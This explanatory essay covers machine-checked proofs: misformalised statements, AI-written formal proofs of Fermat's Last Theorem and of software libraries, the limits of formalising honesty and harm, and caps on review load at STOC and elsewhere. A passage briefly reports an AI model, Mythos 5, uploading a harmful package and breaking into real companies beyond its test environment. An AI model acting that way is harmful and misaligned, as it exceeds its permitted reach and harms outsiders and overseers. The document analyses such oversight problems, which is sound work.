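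It therefore doesn't matter who wrote the proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Naito's objection to AI checkers is weak here, because the checker's kernel applies fixed rules and is short enough for experts to examine closely.

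An overseer is left with the definitions, the statement, and the axioms (unproved assumptions) that the proof relies on, which Lean can list.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any *n* greater than 2. In English, "for any" is ambiguous, and whoever writes the formal statement has to choose a meaning:

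Intended: for all positive *a*, *b*, *c* and **every** *n* > 2, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

Mistaken: for all positive *a*, *b*, *c* there is **some** *n* > 2 such that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A few lines are enough to prove the weaker statement that, for any positive integers *a*, *b* and *c*, the equation *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ fails for some *n* greater than 2. If the equation fails at *n* = 3, the proof is done. If it holds there, then *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³, so *c* is larger than both *a* and *b*. Multiplying by *c* gives *c*⁴ = *c* × *a*³ + *c* × *b*³, which is larger than *a*⁴ + *b*⁴, so the equation fails at *n* = 4. A proof assistant's kernel would correctly accept this argument even if the author had labelled it "Fermat's Last Theorem".

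Definitions can cause the same trouble. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it stops at zero, so 100 − 150 = 0. Suppose a bank tries to prove that its software prevents overdrafts by proving "balance − withdrawal ≥ 0". In natural numbers, that is true of any software, including a program that lets a customer with $100 withdraw $150. With integers, the result would be −50 and the kernel would reject the proof.

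Both mistakes would go unnoticed because they make the statement easier to prove. If a mistake made the statement false, the AI would fail to prove it and someone would probably investigate. More reading time would hardly help with either example, since each statement fits on one line. To spot the mistake, the reader has to know the subject and, in the bank's case, how Lean subtracts.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

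Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and other mathematicians spent months verifying it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof. Claude wrote it largely on its own in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. At a guess of ten words a line, one person would take about seven years to read it.

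Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip nearly all of that. The formal statement takes one line, and the definitions behind it cover little more than whole numbers, addition and powers. A badly chosen definition in an intermediate theorem would do no harm, provided the final statement still follows. A mathematician who wanted to reuse an intermediate theorem would also have to read its statement and the definitions it depends on.

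Fermat's theorem is a favourable example because it is easy to state. By contrast, a theorem about fluid flow depends on definitions of smoothness, derivatives and what counts as a solution, and an error in any of them could turn it into a different theorem.

The kernel also can't determine who deserves credit for the ideas in a proof. Mathematicians had been developing ways to encode Wiles's proof since the computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed the project about a decade after its publication, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort in 2024. Buzzard called Claude's proof an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". A reader needs to know the literature to work out how much Claude's proof owes to earlier people's ideas.

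A machine-checked proof also doesn't give anyone an understanding of why the theorem is true. This matters less for Fermat's Last Theorem, because people had already studied Wiles's argument for three decades. But when an AI system proves something new, nobody may be able to explain the idea behind the proof, including the people who submit it for publication.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

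The same method works on software because a program's behaviour follows exact rules. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a collaboration with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The project started from existing fuzz tests, programs that feed a library random inputs and check for crashes. These tests can cover only a tiny share of possible inputs, since there are more than a trillion five-byte inputs alone. A million random five-byte tests without a crash suggest that fewer than about three in a million such inputs cause one, but an attacker needs only one crashing input and can search for it. A proof covers every input, including the rare ones that random tests are likely to miss.

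According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned the expected result of each test into a formal property of the compiled program. The property is that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified them. The work took a few weeks.

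The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers 239 test programs. A library may contain functions that none of these tests use.
- A program that calmly returns the wrong answer satisfies the property.
- The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. If the model differs from the real machine, the guarantee may not carry over.
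- Claude patched some libraries before proving anything about them, so those proofs don't apply to copies without the patches.

Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, not RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes x86 as notably harder to model and presents what the two companies believe is the first published end-to-end proof of this kind for an x86 Linux program. Like Anthropic and Theorem, Zellic and V12 work on the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

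Google DeepMind's project on the messaging app Signal gives the best indication of how much people still have to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had agents prove security properties of Signal's code, such as that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications (formal statements of what the code should do), and Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specifications.

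| Project | Lines of machine-checked proof | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | A one-line statement and its definitions |
| 123 software libraries | 180 million | The properties for 239 test programs, and the model of the machine |
| Signal | 6.5 million | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules |

The figure for the libraries comes from *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026). For Signal, people have to trust one line for every 250 lines of proof. They could read 26,000 lines in about 18 hours at an ordinary pace, but checking a specification for subtle mistakes would take far longer.

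The Signal team also had a way to test the specification besides reading it. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and that checked proofs showed each one violated a security theorem. The bank's faulty statement would have failed this kind of test, because it stays true whatever bug someone plants. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and the project covered only one-to-one messaging in a small test program, left out key generation, and assumed the underlying cryptography is sound.

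In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude translate part of Anthropic's software into Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a run doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. If Claude's translation leaves out part of the program, a proof about the translation doesn't cover that part.

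### Why honesty has no formal statement

"The program does not crash" is easy to formalise because it refers only to the state of a computer, such as which memory addresses the program touches and how it exits. Overseers of AI mostly care about properties that nobody knows how to define in those terms.

A model is dishonest when it asserts something it believes to be false. Stating this formally would require defining belief as a condition on the numbers inside the network. When Anthropic's researchers studied the Mythos 5 incident, they could not always agree on what it means for a model to hold a belief, even though they had the whole transcript and the model itself.

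Harm depends on the world outside the computer. Programmers upload packages to PyPI every day, but Mythos 5's upload was harmful because of what the package did to the strangers who ran it. A proof of harmlessness would need a model of those strangers and their systems, and the model could be wrong. Before July, Anthropic believed that its test machines were offline. If someone had used that assumption to prove that Claude could not harm any outside organisation, the proof would have been valid, but Claude would still have broken into real companies.

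Developers could prove a substitute for safety, for example that a model never produces any phrase on a banned list, but a model can do plenty of harm without those phrases. Proofs about the ordinary software around a model seem more useful. A developer might prove that a test environment forwards no traffic to the internet, or that an agent cannot delete a file without a valid permission. Such proofs could spare people from watching for whole categories of accident, but they wouldn't cover the harm an agent can do with the permissions it has.

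### A conference limits submissions

Even if every paper submitted to a conference came with a checked proof, people would still need to judge whether the results are interesting. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to protect its reviewers' time by limiting how much they receive. Its programme committee wrote that AI has made it much easier for authors to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them.

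STOC received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, have since grown by 50% and 66% in a single year. The committee, which has 99 members, adopted these rules for 2027 as an experiment:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions carry the authors' names, and STOC posts them publicly. One purpose is to let reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality.
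- Authors must submit a video explaining the work, or STOC treats the paper as withdrawn.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, with disclosure.

The call for papers lets authors ask STOC for exceptions.

The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new policies. The public list on STOC's website has 1,665. If three committee members read each paper, each member would have about 50 papers, compared with 24 before, although outside reviewers do some of the work. The rules did not keep the total near its old level, but nobody can tell how many papers would have arrived without them. A limit per author doesn't restrict the number of authors, though it seems to affect some people, since one author's name appears on five consecutive entries.

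STOC's video requirement means that an author must appear on screen and present the work for 20 to 30 minutes. A reviewer may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering its technical merits, but STOC's instructions do not require reviewers to watch any of the videos. Watching them all would take about 700 hours, which would defeat the purpose. Like the fee that Takáts proposed for each bank report, the video places some of the burden of a submission on the sender. It also tests whether the author understands the result, which a proof checker can't do.

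Making a video burdens careful authors too. In *The STOC Video*, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts (2026) says she spent about half a week on a polished video for an earlier edition of the conference. STOC doesn't ask for polish, so most authors can spend less time, but someone who explains badly or is nervous on camera could have a good paper rejected.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, set its 2027 limit at 20 papers per author, or one for people who have never published at a major AI conference. STOC's committee reports that ICLR nevertheless received 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000 a year earlier. The lower limit for newcomers is easy to apply, but it makes a student with two good papers hold one back even though an established researcher can submit 20 weak ones.

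### Capping volume without judging content

Naito's August 2026 proposal would apply limits like these to patent offices, courts and journals. An institution can't easily select the best submissions, because an AI judge may be wrong and human judges would use up the hours the limit is meant to save. Naito therefore suggests estimating the reading load from features a program can count, such as pages, claims and references. A patent application with fifty claims and 120 pages would count more toward the cap than one with three claims and ten pages. The institution would admit submissions up to the cap, and anyone who exceeds it could still get in by another route, such as by accepting a wait tied to their identity.

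The argument for a cap rests on compound growth. If reviewers have a fixed number of hours, the time until they are overloaded is

years = ln(hours available ÷ hours needed now) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth in load)

Doubling the staff delays the point at which reviewers run out of time by 2.6 years if the load grows by 30% a year, and by 5 years if it grows by 15%. If a cap stops growth altogether, reviewers never run out of time. A tool that permanently removed 95% of the reading would add 11.4 years at 30% growth, but only 2.7 years if submissions tripled every year, as ICLR's just did.

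However, AI tools may keep improving over eleven years. Naito's own mathematics shows that reviewers never run out of time if their capacity grows by a larger percentage each year than the load does. The case for a cap is therefore strongest where a person must still read each item and no tool can safely do it instead.

In Naito's simulations, the cap delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. In most of the simulations, that advantage disappears if the cap's effect fades within about six years, which might happen if people learn to get around it. The simulations use assumed values rather than measurements. Naito presents the design as a way to gain time.

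A cap that ignores content delays good work along with bad. An inventor may need 120 pages to describe a complicated machine, and someone with an urgent court case may be unable to wait. Identity checks reduce people's privacy somewhat, and a rich company can pay to get around the restrictions. Naito acknowledges these problems and calls for better versions of the waiting rule.

An AI developer is in an easier position than a journal because it controls how many agents it runs. It could allow only as many runs as its monitors and reviewers can properly cover, without turning away outsiders or checking anyone's identity. It would lose the work the extra agents would have done, and a developer racing its competitors may be reluctant to accept that.
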